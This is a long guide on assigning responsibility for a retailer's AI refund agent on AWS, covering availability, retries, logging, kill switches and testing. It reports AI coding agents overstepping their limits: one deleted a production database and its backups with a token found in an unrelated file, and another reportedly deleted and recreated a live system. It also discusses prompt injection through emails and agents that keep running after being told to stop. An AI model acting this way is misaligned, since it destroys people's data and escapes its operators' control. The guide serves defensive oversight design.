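A service level agreement (SLA) states how much of each month a service should be available and what the provider owes if it falls short. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers calls to models on Bedrock, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* covers calls to Gemini models.

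| Term | Models on Bedrock | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly uptime | 99.9% | 99.5%, or 95% for some models |
| What counts against it | The share of requests that return a 500 error, averaged over five-minute intervals | Periods of at least five minutes in which more than 5% of requests fail |
| Credit on later bills | 10%, rising to 25% below 99% uptime and 100% below 95% | 10%, rising to 25% below 99% and 50% below 95% |
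| Claim | With request logs, by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident | With log files, within 30 days |
| Exclusions | Include the customer's own actions, such as disabling an encryption key | Include errors caused by quotas |

The same fault can count under one agreement but not the other. If 4% of model calls failed, spread evenly over the month, AWS's formula would give 96% uptime and a 25% credit, while Google's would record no downtime. Yet an agent that makes ten model calls per refund and never retries would complete only about 66% of its refunds (0.96^10).

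AWS also counts any five-minute interval without requests as fully available, so if the retailer's backend stops calling a broken model, the retailer can claim for less downtime.

The credits are small compared with the trouble an outage causes. A model that fails completely for four hours in a 30-day month has an uptime of about 99.4%. If the retailer spends 3,000 dollars a month on that model, either company would credit 300 dollars. Both agreements generally make the credit the customer's only remedy, so neither company would pay for the staff who answered shoppers during the outage.

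Terms for the managed runtime that hosts the agent are weaker or harder to find. Microsoft states that Foundry Agent Service has no SLA for availability or for the durability of stored data. Google Cloud's index of agreements has no entry named for its agent runtime. The *Vertex AI Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)* lists services such as training, prediction and pipelines.

AWS commits to offering an SLA for every paid, generally available service, which should include AgentCore. But the Bedrock SLA covers only calls to models, so the retailer can't assume that its 99.9% availability commitment applies to the AgentCore runtime. The retailer should get AgentCore's own terms from AWS before it writes "AWS" beside availability in its matrix.

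### The dependency sum

The refund agent can finish its work only when the runtime, the model, the gateway and the payments service are all up. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are up at once about 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴).

| What the agent depends on | Combined availability | Downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One service at 99.9% | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
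| Four services at 99.9% | 99.6% | 173 minutes |
| Three at 99.9% and a model at 99.5% | 99.2% | 345 minutes |
| Three at 99.9% and a model at 95% | 94.7% | 38 hours |

The percentages set when customers are owed service credits, so actual availability could be higher or lower. The calculation also leaves out the order system, the login service and the retailer's own backend, and a failure in any of them can stop a refund.

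Real services don't fail independently. In October 2025, an AWS outage lasted 15 hours and took several customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT, according to the Financial Times story *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that AWS blamed a bug in its automation software. At the 99.9% rate, 15 hours of downtime would take more than 20 months to accumulate.

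When services in a chain fail from a shared cause, their outages overlap, which can reduce the total downtime. If all four services always failed together, the agent would lose 43 minutes a month instead of 173. But a shared cause makes backups less reliable. Two models with 99.9% availability that fail independently would both be down for less than three seconds a month, but if they run in the same region, one fault can stop both for hours.

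A second region speeds up recovery but costs more. For Foundry, Microsoft estimates recovery takes minutes if both regions run all the time, 30 minutes to two hours if the second has only critical parts ready, and two to eight hours if it is set up but inactive. Refunds can usually wait longer than that. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, a 15-hour outage delays about 625. At five minutes each, staff could clear them in about 52 hours of work, which may well cost less than keeping a second region ready all year.

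### Retries that pay twice

Suppose the agent asks the payments company to refund Ana 150 dollars. The company pays, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The agent can't distinguish this from a request that never got through. If it tries again, Ana may receive 300 dollars in two payments, each below the 200-dollar cap.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a number that identifies one refund and stays the same on every attempt. A payments company that supports these keys pays the first request and returns the original result for any repeat. The retailer's refund tool should create the key from the refund case, not from the tool call. The model may make a new call after a timeout, and a key based on that call would make the second payment look like a new refund.

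In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) tested a related idea, a signed authorisation that works only once. Their prototype rejected all four attempts to reuse one. The tests used prepared cases and no live model, so they show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often agents repeat payments.

Before AgentCore's general release, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Preview) FAQs* advertised "checkpointing and recovery capabilities" for interrupted agents. If an agent is interrupted while issuing a refund, recovering its session doesn't establish whether the payment went through. The application team still has to make the agent look up the refund at the payments company before it pays.

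### Quotas, loops and changing models

AWS limits how much each account can use, and most of the limits apply per region. Customers can ask AWS to raise some limits but not others, according to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The managed harness shares the limits of AgentCore Runtime. A retailer that raised its quota in only one region could move its agent to another during an outage and find the default quota still in force there, and the backlog of emails would make the shortfall worse. Microsoft advises Foundry customers to allocate full quota in both regions beforehand.

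Automatic scaling doesn't protect the retailer from an agent that repeats itself. If the order system returns an error and the model retries every ten seconds, an eight-hour session produces 2,880 billable calls, even with perfect uptime. The application team should limit the number of steps and the spending per email. Since September 2026, AWS has let customers attach their own program to the managed harness to allow or deny each tool call, so the team can enforce the limits outside the model.

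The retailer can also have a second model ready. In October 2026, AWS added fallback to AgentCore's gateway, which tries the next model on a list when the first is overloaded or unreachable. AWS supplies a circuit breaker, on by default, that skips destinations where requests are failing. The customer writes the list, chooses which failures trigger a switch and sets the timeout.

The fallback model needs the same prompt injection tests as the primary model. Heavy traffic alone can trigger the switch to the fallback, so a stranger who floods the support mailbox might influence which model reads the next email. If the only available fallback is much easier to fool, the retailer would do better to pass emails to staff instead.

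A model can also change when nothing has failed. Customers who leave the managed harness on its default settings get whichever model AWS currently recommends, which in November 2026 was Claude Opus 5 in AWS's commercial regions. AWS advises customers who need fixed behaviour to name a model, but they can use that model only until its supplier retires it. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, points out that Microsoft's agreement for OpenAI models covers neither retirement nor a decline in quality. Somebody at the retailer has to read the retirement notices and test a replacement before the current model is retired.

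### When a check is unreachable

If the software that checks refunds stops responding, the agent can either stop too (failing closed) or continue without the check (failing open).

| Unreachable service | If the agent stops | If it continues | Better choice for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway's rule engine | Refunds wait | The 200-dollar cap no longer applies | Stop |
| Login service | Shoppers can't discuss their orders | Ben may see Ana's address | Stop, except for general questions |
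| Rate limiter | Honest callers wait | A loop or an attack runs faster for a while | Continue, if the cap still works |

At 1,000 refunds a day, the 173 minutes in the dependency sum would delay about 120 refunds a month. If the system failed open, it would pay those refunds on time and nearly all correctly, but a single hostile email during those minutes could cost the retailer far more than 200 dollars. Recovering that money would be harder for the retailer than waiting for a refund would be for shoppers.

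Gong and colleagues also recommend failing closed when a system can't verify its policy, approvals or state. They add that an organisation should define its manual route before an outage, including who may authorise payments and what evidence they keep. Otherwise staff will improvise one that bypasses the controls. Microsoft suggests falling back to email or phone support, which suits the retailer because its shoppers already write by email. But staff who pay refunds by hand must use the same case numbers as the agent, or the agent may pay the same shoppers again when it works through the backlog.

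The matrix should name the person who decided whether the agent stops or continues when a check fails. AWS made that choice for its gateway rate limits, which let requests through during a temporary fault. In the agent's own code, a developer may have made it by accident, with a line that catches any error from the check and issues the refund anyway. A tester can see whether this happens by making the check return an error and attempting a one-dollar refund. The manager responsible for refund losses should decide what the agent does when the check fails, and the application team should build it.

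### The Kiro incident at AWS

An agent can also cause an outage. In December 2025, a cost-reporting service at AWS went down after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to fix a problem. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, the tool decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used.

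Amazon rejected the explanation but confirmed much of what happened. It wrote that a misconfigured role had interrupted one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It blamed user error and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

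Amazon's statement doesn't confirm the 13 hours or the decision to delete. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

In both accounts, the engineer's access was too broad, which matters more for dividing controls than whether the AI was to blame. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools received the same permissions as the person using them, and that nobody had required the usual second approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

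Amazon is probably right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. That is a reason to give an agent a narrower role than that of the engineer who starts it, since the engineer no longer makes the final decision to run each command.

### The PocketOS deletion on Railway

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies, and it kept its database on Railway, a hosting platform. According to the founder's account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its volume-level backups with one request to Railway. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that it took nine seconds and that the agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a separate copy for tests.

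The agent had found a Railway token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and The Daily WTF quotes Crane as saying that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. The token covered the whole account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the difference obvious. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command, Railway deleted the volume immediately.

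Crane wrote that the agent had deleted the backups, while Abdelwahab says the command made them look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster copies offsite. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware, and Crane announced the recovery on April 27. The agent's written "confession" adds little evidence, because a model's explanation of its actions is newly generated text, not a record of them.

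| Duty | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the role or token | Amazon | PocketOS, which chose the token; Railway, which designed the choice |
| Delay or prevent deletion | Amazon | Railway |
| Keep separate backups | Amazon | Railway for its disaster copies; PocketOS for a copy outside Railway |

Amazon was both provider and user in its case, so it owned every duty. A clear division of responsibility therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone does the work well.

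PocketOS shares the blame for the token, but Railway was responsible for the lack of a delay when a program deleted data. Railway already gave people 48 hours to change their minds about a deletion, and only Railway could give programs the same protection. It has since done so, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. PocketOS could have protected itself without Railway's help by keeping a copy of its data with another company, under a login that the token couldn't reach.

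### Backups for the refund agent

A cloud provider may keep an agent running without backing up the agent's data. Foundry Agent Service doesn't replicate an agent's state, create backups or restore an earlier version, and Microsoft offers no supported way to recover a deleted conversation. In the service's standard mode, customers keep the agent's data in their own databases. This gives them more control over recovery, but their own staff and software can delete the data directly.

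Several of the protections have gaps that are easy to miss:

- A delete lock stops someone from deleting a whole database account but doesn't protect the data inside it.
- Continuous backup of the database works only if the customer turned it on before the loss.
- Microsoft's ready-made AI roles can delete an agent's data, and none of them is read-only for these operations, so the customer has to write a narrower role.

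The retailer would have the same duties on AgentCore, whichever team holds them. The application team should keep the agent's code, instructions and gateway rules in version control so it can rebuild the agent without the old machine. The internal platform team should keep copies of the order database and the agent's long-term memory in a separate account and deny the agent's role access to those copies. The platform team's permission boundary for that role should also prevent it from deleting orders.

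Restoring a backup can cause losses. Suppose a fault destroys the order database at 11:00 and the platform team restores the copy from 9:00. The restored records lack every refund the agent paid in those two hours, so a shopper who writes again could be refunded twice. Case numbers may not prevent this, because the tool might assign new numbers to cases missing from the restored records. Before anyone restarts the agent, the platform team has to download the payments company's list of refunds since 9:00 and add them to the database.

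## Logging, detection and stopping an agent

The payments company's list of refunds shows how much the agent paid and when, but not which email led to a payment or why the agent accepted the claim. To explain a wrong refund, the retailer has to combine that list with AWS's records and its own.

### What each side can see

AWS can identify who calls its services and can record each call in its CloudTrail log. The retailer's software has the shopper's email, the prompt built from it and the case number. The retailer's staff may eventually learn whether the lamp was broken.

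AWS also redacts part of what its gateway logs. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* includes a sample record of a tool call that shows the tool's name but replaces its inputs and result with "REDACTED". Such a record would show that the agent called the refund tool successfully at 10:07, but not that it asked for 150 dollars. The redaction keeps shoppers' details from people who only read logs, but it means the retailer has to record refund amounts itself.

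The main identity field in the sample record reads "anonymous", even though the caller had logged in with a signed token. The caller's identifier appears among the token's details, so an alert that searched only the main field would miss it. The sample dates from AgentCore's 2025 preview, so the application team should check a current record before relying on any field.

Running the email through the agent again won't reliably fill the gaps, as Microsoft points out, because the model's response may change.

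### Tracing one wrong refund

Suppose Ben's lamp arrives intact, but an email claims it arrived in pieces and the agent refunds 150 dollars. A finance employee notices a week later. If every log was on, an investigator could follow the refund back through five records:

| Record | Who writes it | What it shows | Link to the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refunds | Payments company | 150 dollars at 10:07, case 4471 | Case number |
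| Agent's own log | Application team's code | Case 4471 came from session B | Session ID |
| Application log in CloudWatch | AWS | Session B, request 17: the text sent to the agent and its reply | Request ID |
| CloudTrail | AWS | Request 17: the backend's role made the call | Request ID |
| Backend's log | Team that maintains the backend | Request 17 and session B belong to Ben's login | None needed |

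The request ID links AWS's CloudTrail record to the application log. CloudTrail shows that the call came from the backend's role, not a developer's, and the application log shows the false claim in the text the backend sent. AWS describes this method for commands that people run inside a session. The logs of ordinary requests also contain a request ID, according to AWS's *AgentCore generated runtime observability data*, so the method should work for them too.

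The tool call is harder to link to the other records because the gateway handles it as a separate request with its own ID, so the agent's code should log the session ID and the case number together before it calls the refund tool. Without that entry, the investigator has to match records by time, which works poorly when the agent is answering several emails at once.

AWS's application log has no field for the end user. If the backend doesn't log which shopper each session belongs to, the logs can't link session B to a shopper. CloudTrail can't identify the shopper either, because the same backend calls the agent for everyone. The order would still show whose purchase the agent refunded, but not who wrote the email, which could matter if Ben denies writing it.

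Sharing an execution role can also make it harder to trace an action to one agent. If the refund agent and the photo agent share a role and one of them opens Ana's order at 10:06, AWS's application logs still show which agent received each request, but an order system that identifies callers by role can't show which agent opened the record.

### Which logs are on

CloudTrail divides its records into management events, such as someone creating a gateway, and data events, such as an agent using one. It keeps recent management events for every customer. CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default and charges extra for them, according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

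| Record on AWS | On by default? | What the retailer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to agents and gateways | Yes | Create a trail to keep a lasting record |
| Calls to models on Bedrock | Yes | Create a trail to keep a lasting record |
| Tool calls through the gateway | No | Enable data events and pay extra |
| Files that the agent opens in S3 | No | Enable data events and pay extra |
| Text sent to the agent, and its replies | No | Turn on observability for the agent |
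| Traces and logs from the memory service | No | Enable them separately |

The second row comes from AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* and doesn't cover calls the agent makes to a model hosted by an outside company. AWS requires a one-time setup before customers can view AgentCore's metrics and traces.

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both automatically record changes to a customer's settings in their general logs, but the customer usually has to switch on detailed records of what programs did with its data.

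The retailer therefore has to turn on most of the logging that would explain a wrong refund, and turning it on afterwards doesn't recover the missing days. AWS also leaves gateway data events out of the event history that customers can search without any setup, so an investigator who finds nothing there could wrongly conclude that the agent made no tool calls.

With an agent this small, a team is more likely to forget to turn on logging than to decide against paying for it. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day with five tool calls each, the gateway produces about 150,000 records a month, and logging them will probably cost little compared with the model.

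### The 2023 theft of US government email

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email that 22 organisations kept in Microsoft's cloud, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had failed to protect a key that it used to sign login tokens, and customers could neither see nor replace that key.

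The State Department discovered the theft in June and told Microsoft. It could detect the theft because its more expensive licence included a record of each time someone opened a mailbox item, and its staff had written an alert that searched those records. Customers on cheaper licences didn't get the records, so they couldn't have found the theft that way.

| Duty | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Protect the signing key | Microsoft |
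| Produce the mailbox records | Microsoft, for customers who paid |
| Read them and raise the alarm | Customer |

In July 2023, after working with the US cyber security agency CISA, Microsoft said it would give customers on standard licences more detailed logs at no extra charge. It also raised the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. Microsoft made the more detailed logs available to all US federal agencies in February 2024.

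Providers can reasonably charge for logs that cost money to store and that many customers never read. Charging is much harder to justify when a log is the customer's only way to notice that the provider's own control has failed. AWS's charge for data events is easier to defend, because any customer can buy them without changing its licence, and they mostly record the activity of the customer's own programs. AWS could still turn on tool-call records by default for new gateways and let customers opt out.

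### Six duties in one log

A "Logging" entry in a matrix can cover at least six duties without listing them, and a team that has enabled a log may believe it has done all of them.

| Duty | What it means for the refund agent | Suggested owner |
|---|---|---|
| Enable | Turn on data events and the agent's application logs | Internal platform team for data events, application team for the agent |
| Collect | Bring AWS's records, the backend's log and the refund tool's log together | Internal platform team |
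| Protect | Stop the agent, and the people who change it, from altering its records | Internal platform team |
| Retain | Keep records long enough to answer a disputed refund, within the limits set for personal data | Manager responsible for refund losses |
| Read | Respond to alerts and look for wrong refunds that no alert caught | Application team |
| Act | Stop the agent and recover the money | Whoever is on call |

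The internal platform team can protect the log by copying it to a separate account where the agent's role has no permissions. The agent needs permission to add entries to its own log but not to delete them.

Reading the logs takes the most judgement. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, publishes a ready-made detection rule, reproduced in detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime*. The rule raises an alert when an agent's role does anything other than call models, AgentCore's own services or logging services, on the assumption that it normally calls nothing else. The refund agent would trigger an alert whenever it opened a spreadsheet in S3 as part of its normal work, so the application team would have to confirm each normal use and exclude it. The rule also relies on CloudTrail, which doesn't record who opened a file unless the customer has enabled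 data events. Without those events, the rule would miss file access, and a team might mistake the lack of alerts for a lack of misuse.

CoSAI lists six kinds of telemetry (records that software produces as it runs) for agents:

| CoSAI's field | Example from the refund agent | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and session context | Refund agent, session B | AWS |
| Tool and interface calls with their inputs | Refund tool, 150 dollars, case 4471 | AWS for the call, application team for the inputs |
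| Chain of reasoning, if available | "The email says the lamp is in pieces" | Application team, if the model's supplier exposes it |
| Messages between agents | The photo agent's verdict on the lamp | Application team |
| Human overrides | An employee cancelled a refund | Application team |
| Attempts to cross a boundary | The gateway refused 5,000 dollars | AWS, once the retailer turns on the gateway's logs |

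The retailer should add fields for the shopper and the business result to the log. "Session context" might include the shopper, but CoSAI doesn't say so. Without the result, someone reading the log can't tell a correct $150 refund from a wrong one. The reasoning field is weak evidence of why an agent acted, as was the PocketOS agent's "confession".

### Evidence on detecting agent incidents

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell detection or access tools. Stojan (2026) collects several in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* In a February 2026 survey of 300 enterprise leaders by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The survey measured confidence, so a company could report being very confident without ever having traced an incident to an agent.

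Stojan also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note from June, which reports that 68% of organisations can't reliably distinguish agents from people in their logs, 43% rely on shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents use a person's identity. These percentages are rough, because the note draws on vendor-sponsored surveys with differing methods, and the Alliance describes it as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. However, sharing accounts or letting agents use a person's identity would make it hard to tell agents from people in the logs.

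Check Point, another security company, reported that its detections of longer prompt injection texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of the prompts it observed. Some of the rise could reflect better detection. The prompts came from many kinds of AI use, but if the same share applied to a mailbox that receives 1,000 emails a day, the refund agent would read about ten such texts daily.

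None of these figures measures how long organisations take to notice a real incident. The retailer can measure its own detection time by deliberately issuing a harmless incorrect refund and timing how long it takes someone to ask about it.

### Four ways to stop the agent

| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | Anyone with the permission and the session ID | One session | Other sessions, and a backend that can open new ones |
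| Deny the role's permissions | Anyone who can edit the role | AWS calls by every session that uses the role | Code in the microVM, and calls that use a separate key |
| Block the gateway | Gateway's administrator | All tool calls through the gateway | The model, its costs and any direct connections |
| Disable the refund tool | Gateway's administrator or payments company | New refunds through that tool | Order lookups and replies to shoppers |

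None of the four recalls a refund that the payments company has already accepted. After the tool is disabled, the agent may also go on telling shoppers that their money is on its way, so the backend should hold the agent's replies until someone has read them.

According to AWS's *Stop a running session*, an application can end a session immediately. It needs the session's ID to do so, and AWS tells applications to keep track of their active sessions. AWS's sample code adds an ID to its list only after the call to the agent returns successfully. If the call times out while the agent is still working, the code never lists that session and can't stop it. The backend should save the ID before making the call.

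*Runaway Agent Issue*, a user's report on GitHub, suggests that ending a session may not always stop an agent. It describes a development agent that fed its own error messages back to itself for about 58 minutes and cost $72.67. When the user tried to stop the session, AWS replied that it did not exist or had already ended, but the agent kept calling the model. Deploying a new version didn't help either, because AgentCore waited for the agent to become idle. The user then blocked the agent's role from calling models, which ended the loop within 30 to 60 seconds but also broke every other session using that role.

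This is a single report without a reply from AWS, and AWS may have fixed the fault. It still gives the retailer a reason not to treat "session not found" as proof that an agent has stopped. AWS's sample code prints almost the same message and continues. An operator should also check that the model calls have stopped. The report is another reason to give each agent its own role.

The default 15-minute idle limit gives little protection against a loop, because AWS counts a session as active while it is handling a request or while the agent's code reports that it has background work to do. At the rate in the GitHub report, a loop that ran to the eight-hour limit would cost about 600 dollars. At the 14-day limit on AgentCore's shared virtual machines, it could cost about 25,000 dollars.

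An alarm on processor use might come too late. AWS warns that this data can arrive up to 60 minutes late, which is longer than the incident lasted. The application team would do better to count model calls in its own code and stop the agent at a fixed number.

AWS wipes a microVM's memory when its session ends, which removes hostile code but also evidence. If the retailer suspects an attack, the person on call could first disable the refund tool, then stop the backend from passing on new emails, copy what the investigators need, and only then end the session. If the agent is simply stuck in a loop, they can end the session straight away.

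### How fast a stop should be

CoSAI gives an example of five levels of intervention:

| Tier | Action | Trigger | Response time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Soft guidance | Minor breach of a threshold | No fixed time | Automated |
| T2 | Active redirection | Agent approaches a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| T3 | Pause and review | Breach of policy | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
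| T4 | Immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5 | Emergency shutdown | Existential risk | Immediate | Security chief or executive |

A person can respond fast enough for the lower tiers but not for the upper two, because an incident commander can't read an alert, judge it and find the right session in ten seconds. The tools may also be too slow. AWS allows up to 30 seconds for changes to its gateway limits to take effect, and the role change in the GitHub report took at least that long. Of the methods above, only ending the session could meet the T4 time, if it works as AWS describes.

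The retailer could meet it by letting software stop the agent under a rule that the incident commander approved in advance. The commander would then decide when to restart the agent.

A ten-second limit is also stricter than the refund agent usually needs. At 1,000 refunds a day, it pays one about every 86 seconds, so a stop that takes a minute typically lets through at most one extra refund. During a flood of hostile emails, the running total at the payments company would limit the loss more reliably than an employee stopping the agent quickly.

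### Incident notice

CoSAI makes the platform provider responsible for telling customers about incidents on its platform, and lists incident service levels among the evidence customers should demand. It doesn't set a deadline, so the retailer has to look for one in AWS's terms or try to negotiate one. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, where it applies, a provider that handles personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach "without undue delay". The customer generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator.

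The customer also has to notify the provider of problems, as the State Department did when it told Microsoft about the stolen email. AWS might never notice a successful prompt injection, because the agent's calls would look legitimate. If the retailer suspects a fault in AWS's isolation or gateway, it should send AWS the request IDs, the times and the agent's name so that AWS can find its own records of the same calls.

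The Cloud Security Alliance recommends deciding before an incident who isolates systems, who preserves evidence and who authorises the restart, with one person leading the response. At the retailer, these jobs would be split between the two teams, and a notice from AWS might reach only one of them. If AWS sends the notice to the employee who opened the account, it may go unread because that person has left. The internal platform team should register a shared address that pages whoever is on call, and that person needs to know which application team to contact.

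## Writing, testing and updating a matrix for one agent

To write a matrix for the refund agent, the retailer has to break the agent's controls into duties small enough to assign each to one party, then find out whether that party can perform it. The version below assumes that the agent runs on AgentCore's microVMs and that the application team wrote its loop. Callers reach the agent through a gateway, and the agent reaches its refund tool also through a gateway.

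### A first draft

1. List the controls and split each into its five duties: setting the default, configuring, operating, checking and responding to failure.
2. Ask the two teams, separately, who performs each duty. Take the providers' answers from their published terms.
3. Name one accountable party per duty.
4. Ask that party to show the setting, login or record it would use.
5. Attach a piece of evidence and a test.

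The teams should answer separately because a shared document may hide their disagreements, with everyone accepting the first name that somebody types. These two duties come from an invented first draft:

| Duty | Platform team's answer | Application team's answer | Provider's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a leaked payments key | Application team | Payments company | Cancels a key when the account's administrator asks | Unowned |
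| Stop the agent in an emergency | Platform team | Application team | AWS ends a session on request | Doubly owned |

Nobody was responsible for asking the payments company to cancel a key. The retailer gives that duty to the application team, whose on-call engineer would probably notice the leak first. In step 4, the retailer finds that the engineer can't do it, because only the finance department can log in to the payments account. The retailer could ask the payments company for a login that can only cancel keys. If the payments company doesn't offer one, somebody in finance has to join the night rota and become the accountable party instead.

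The second problem is that, during an attack, the platform team might end the session at once, which wipes the microVM's memory, while the application team is still copying evidence from it. The retailer makes the application team's on-call engineer accountable for the decision to end the session. The platform team becomes the backup and acts alone only if the engineer hasn't answered within five minutes.

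Several people can still share the work, but only one should hold what *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls "yes or no authority" over it.

Published matrices also break this rule. One in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) makes two roles accountable for putting a new policy into production, a step that requires two signatures. This can be a useful safeguard, but if both people sign a rule that allows $2,000 refunds, the matrix doesn't show which of them is accountable for it. The retailer could keep both signatures but have one person approve the amount and the other approve the test results.

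### The completed matrix

Each cell lists the duties that party is accountable for. The provider is AWS unless the cell names another company. The "refund manager" is responsible for refund losses and makes two decisions that neither technical team should make alone.

The evidence column uses CoSAI's five categories: governance (policies and approvals), technical (configurations and designs), operational (logs and alerts), assessment (results of tests and audits) and attestation (statements from outside auditors).

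| Control | Provider | Internal platform team | Application team | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: role allows only refund work | Default, operate | Check, respond | Configure | Technical: role's policy | Use the role to delete an invented order; expect a refusal |
| Identity: one session per shopper | Default | Check | Configure, operate, respond | Operational: backend's session list | Write as two invented shoppers; neither should learn of the other's order |
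| Credentials: who can run commands in a session | Default, operate | Configure, respond | Check | Technical: organisation-wide policy | Run a command from a developer's account; expect a refusal |
| Credentials: payments key | Payments company: default. AWS: operate | Check | Configure, respond | Assessment: time the last cancellation took | Cancel a test key at night |
| Network: outbound connections and lookups | Default, operate | Configure, respond | Check | Technical: firewall and filter rules | Try the payments company and an unlisted name from a session; expect both to fail |
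| Network: calls to the agent | Default, operate | Check | Configure, respond | Technical: policy on the agent | Call the runtime around the gateway; expect a refusal |
| Tool calls: 200-dollar limit, original account only | Default, operate | Check | Configure, respond | Operational: gateway's record of refusals | Try 200 dollars, 201 dollars and a different account |
| Tool calls: approval of large refunds | Default | Check | Refund manager: configure. Application team: operate, respond | Governance: signed threshold | Change the amount after approval; expect a refusal |
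| Tool calls: what a request may contain | Default | Check | Configure, operate, respond | Technical: code that filters requests | Send a request that names a tool to run; expect a refusal |
| Encryption: who can decrypt memories | Default, operate | Configure, respond | Check | Technical: key's access list | Open an invented shopper's memory from a developer's account; expect a refusal |
| Availability: no refund when a check fails | None | Check | Refund manager: configure. Application team: default, operate, respond | Governance: written decision | Make the check return an error; expect no payment |
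| Availability: backups | Default | Configure, operate, respond | Check | Assessment: result of the last restore | Restore the order database in a separate account |
| Logging: tool calls and opened files | Default, operate | Configure, respond | Check | Operational: CloudTrail data events | Open a file, call a tool and find both records |
| Logging: link between case, session and shopper | None | Check | Default, configure, operate, respond | Operational: agent's and backend's logs | Trace one refund back to a shopper |
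| Response: stopping the agent | Default, operate | Check | Configure, respond | Assessment: time the last stop took | Stop a copy that is stuck in a loop |

The retailer is accountable for 53 of the 75 duties, including all 15 checks. The count doesn't measure effort, since operating a permission system for every AWS customer and reading one policy each count as one duty.

In every row, one party configures the control and another checks it, because someone who misunderstands a rule while writing it will probably misunderstand it again while testing it. The drawback is that the platform team has to learn enough about refunds to test them. If the application team writes the test instructions, it can repeat its misunderstanding in them, so the refund manager should supply the expected results.

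The rows cover one agent and leave out some work, such as erasing a shopper's data. More rows would make the matrix more complete, but each needs a test, and the retailer gains little from rows nobody has time to test.

### Testing the whole agent

Five of the tests cross the boundary between AWS's part and the retailer's.

| Test | How to run it | Passing result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt a forbidden connection | Look up and contact an unlisted name from the agent's session, then from the code interpreter | Every attempt fails, and permitted connections still work | After each release or network change |
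| Call the runtime around the gateway | Call the agent directly from a role other than the gateway's | AWS refuses, and the same request succeeds through the gateway | After each release |
| Revoke a token | Cancel a test credential and send a test refund every minute | Refunds fail within the time the refund manager accepts | Quarterly |
| Restore a backup | Restore the orders and add missing refunds from the payments company's list | The totals match, and the agent refuses to repeat a paid refund | Quarterly |
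| Stop the agent | Start a harmless loop in a copy of the agent and page whoever is on call | Model calls cease within the target time | Monthly and after each release |

Only the last interval comes from CoSAI, which asks for "kill switch" tests monthly or after each deployment for agents at its two highest autonomy levels. The refund agent is at the lower of those two. Under CoSAI's wording, a team that releases twice a year could test only twice a year, so the retailer should test both monthly and after each deployment. For agents that work under a person's approval or supervision, CoSAI asks for a quarterly test of the human override. The other four intervals are suggestions, and a team that rarely changes its agent could reasonably choose longer ones.

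A refusal alone is weak evidence that a control works, because a lookup also fails when the network is down, and a direct call also fails if the tester's role never had permission to call any agent. The tester should give the role the usual permission to call agents, so that only the policy on the refund agent can cause the refusal. The tester should also try to run a command and open a shell, since AWS has a separate permission for each.

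In the stop test, the tester should watch the model calls to see whether the agent has stopped, rather than rely on the confirmation message, because the agent in the GitHub report kept running after AWS replied that its session had ended. The on-call engineer should use their normal login and get no help from an administrator, so that the test shows whether the engineer can stop the agent alone.

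The retailer also needs evidence about the parts it can't test, such as the hardware under its microVM. Outside auditors regularly test AWS's security "of" the cloud. CoSAI's minimum evidence from a cloud provider is a summary of its penetration tests, its service levels for incidents and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether a company's controls worked over a period of time.

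An audit of AWS could find no faults even if the retailer's backend had put Ana and Ben in one session, because the auditor would check whether AWS separates sessions, and it does. The test with two invented shoppers would catch the mistake because it covers the backend, the session and the order system together, but it would not check the locks on the data centre.

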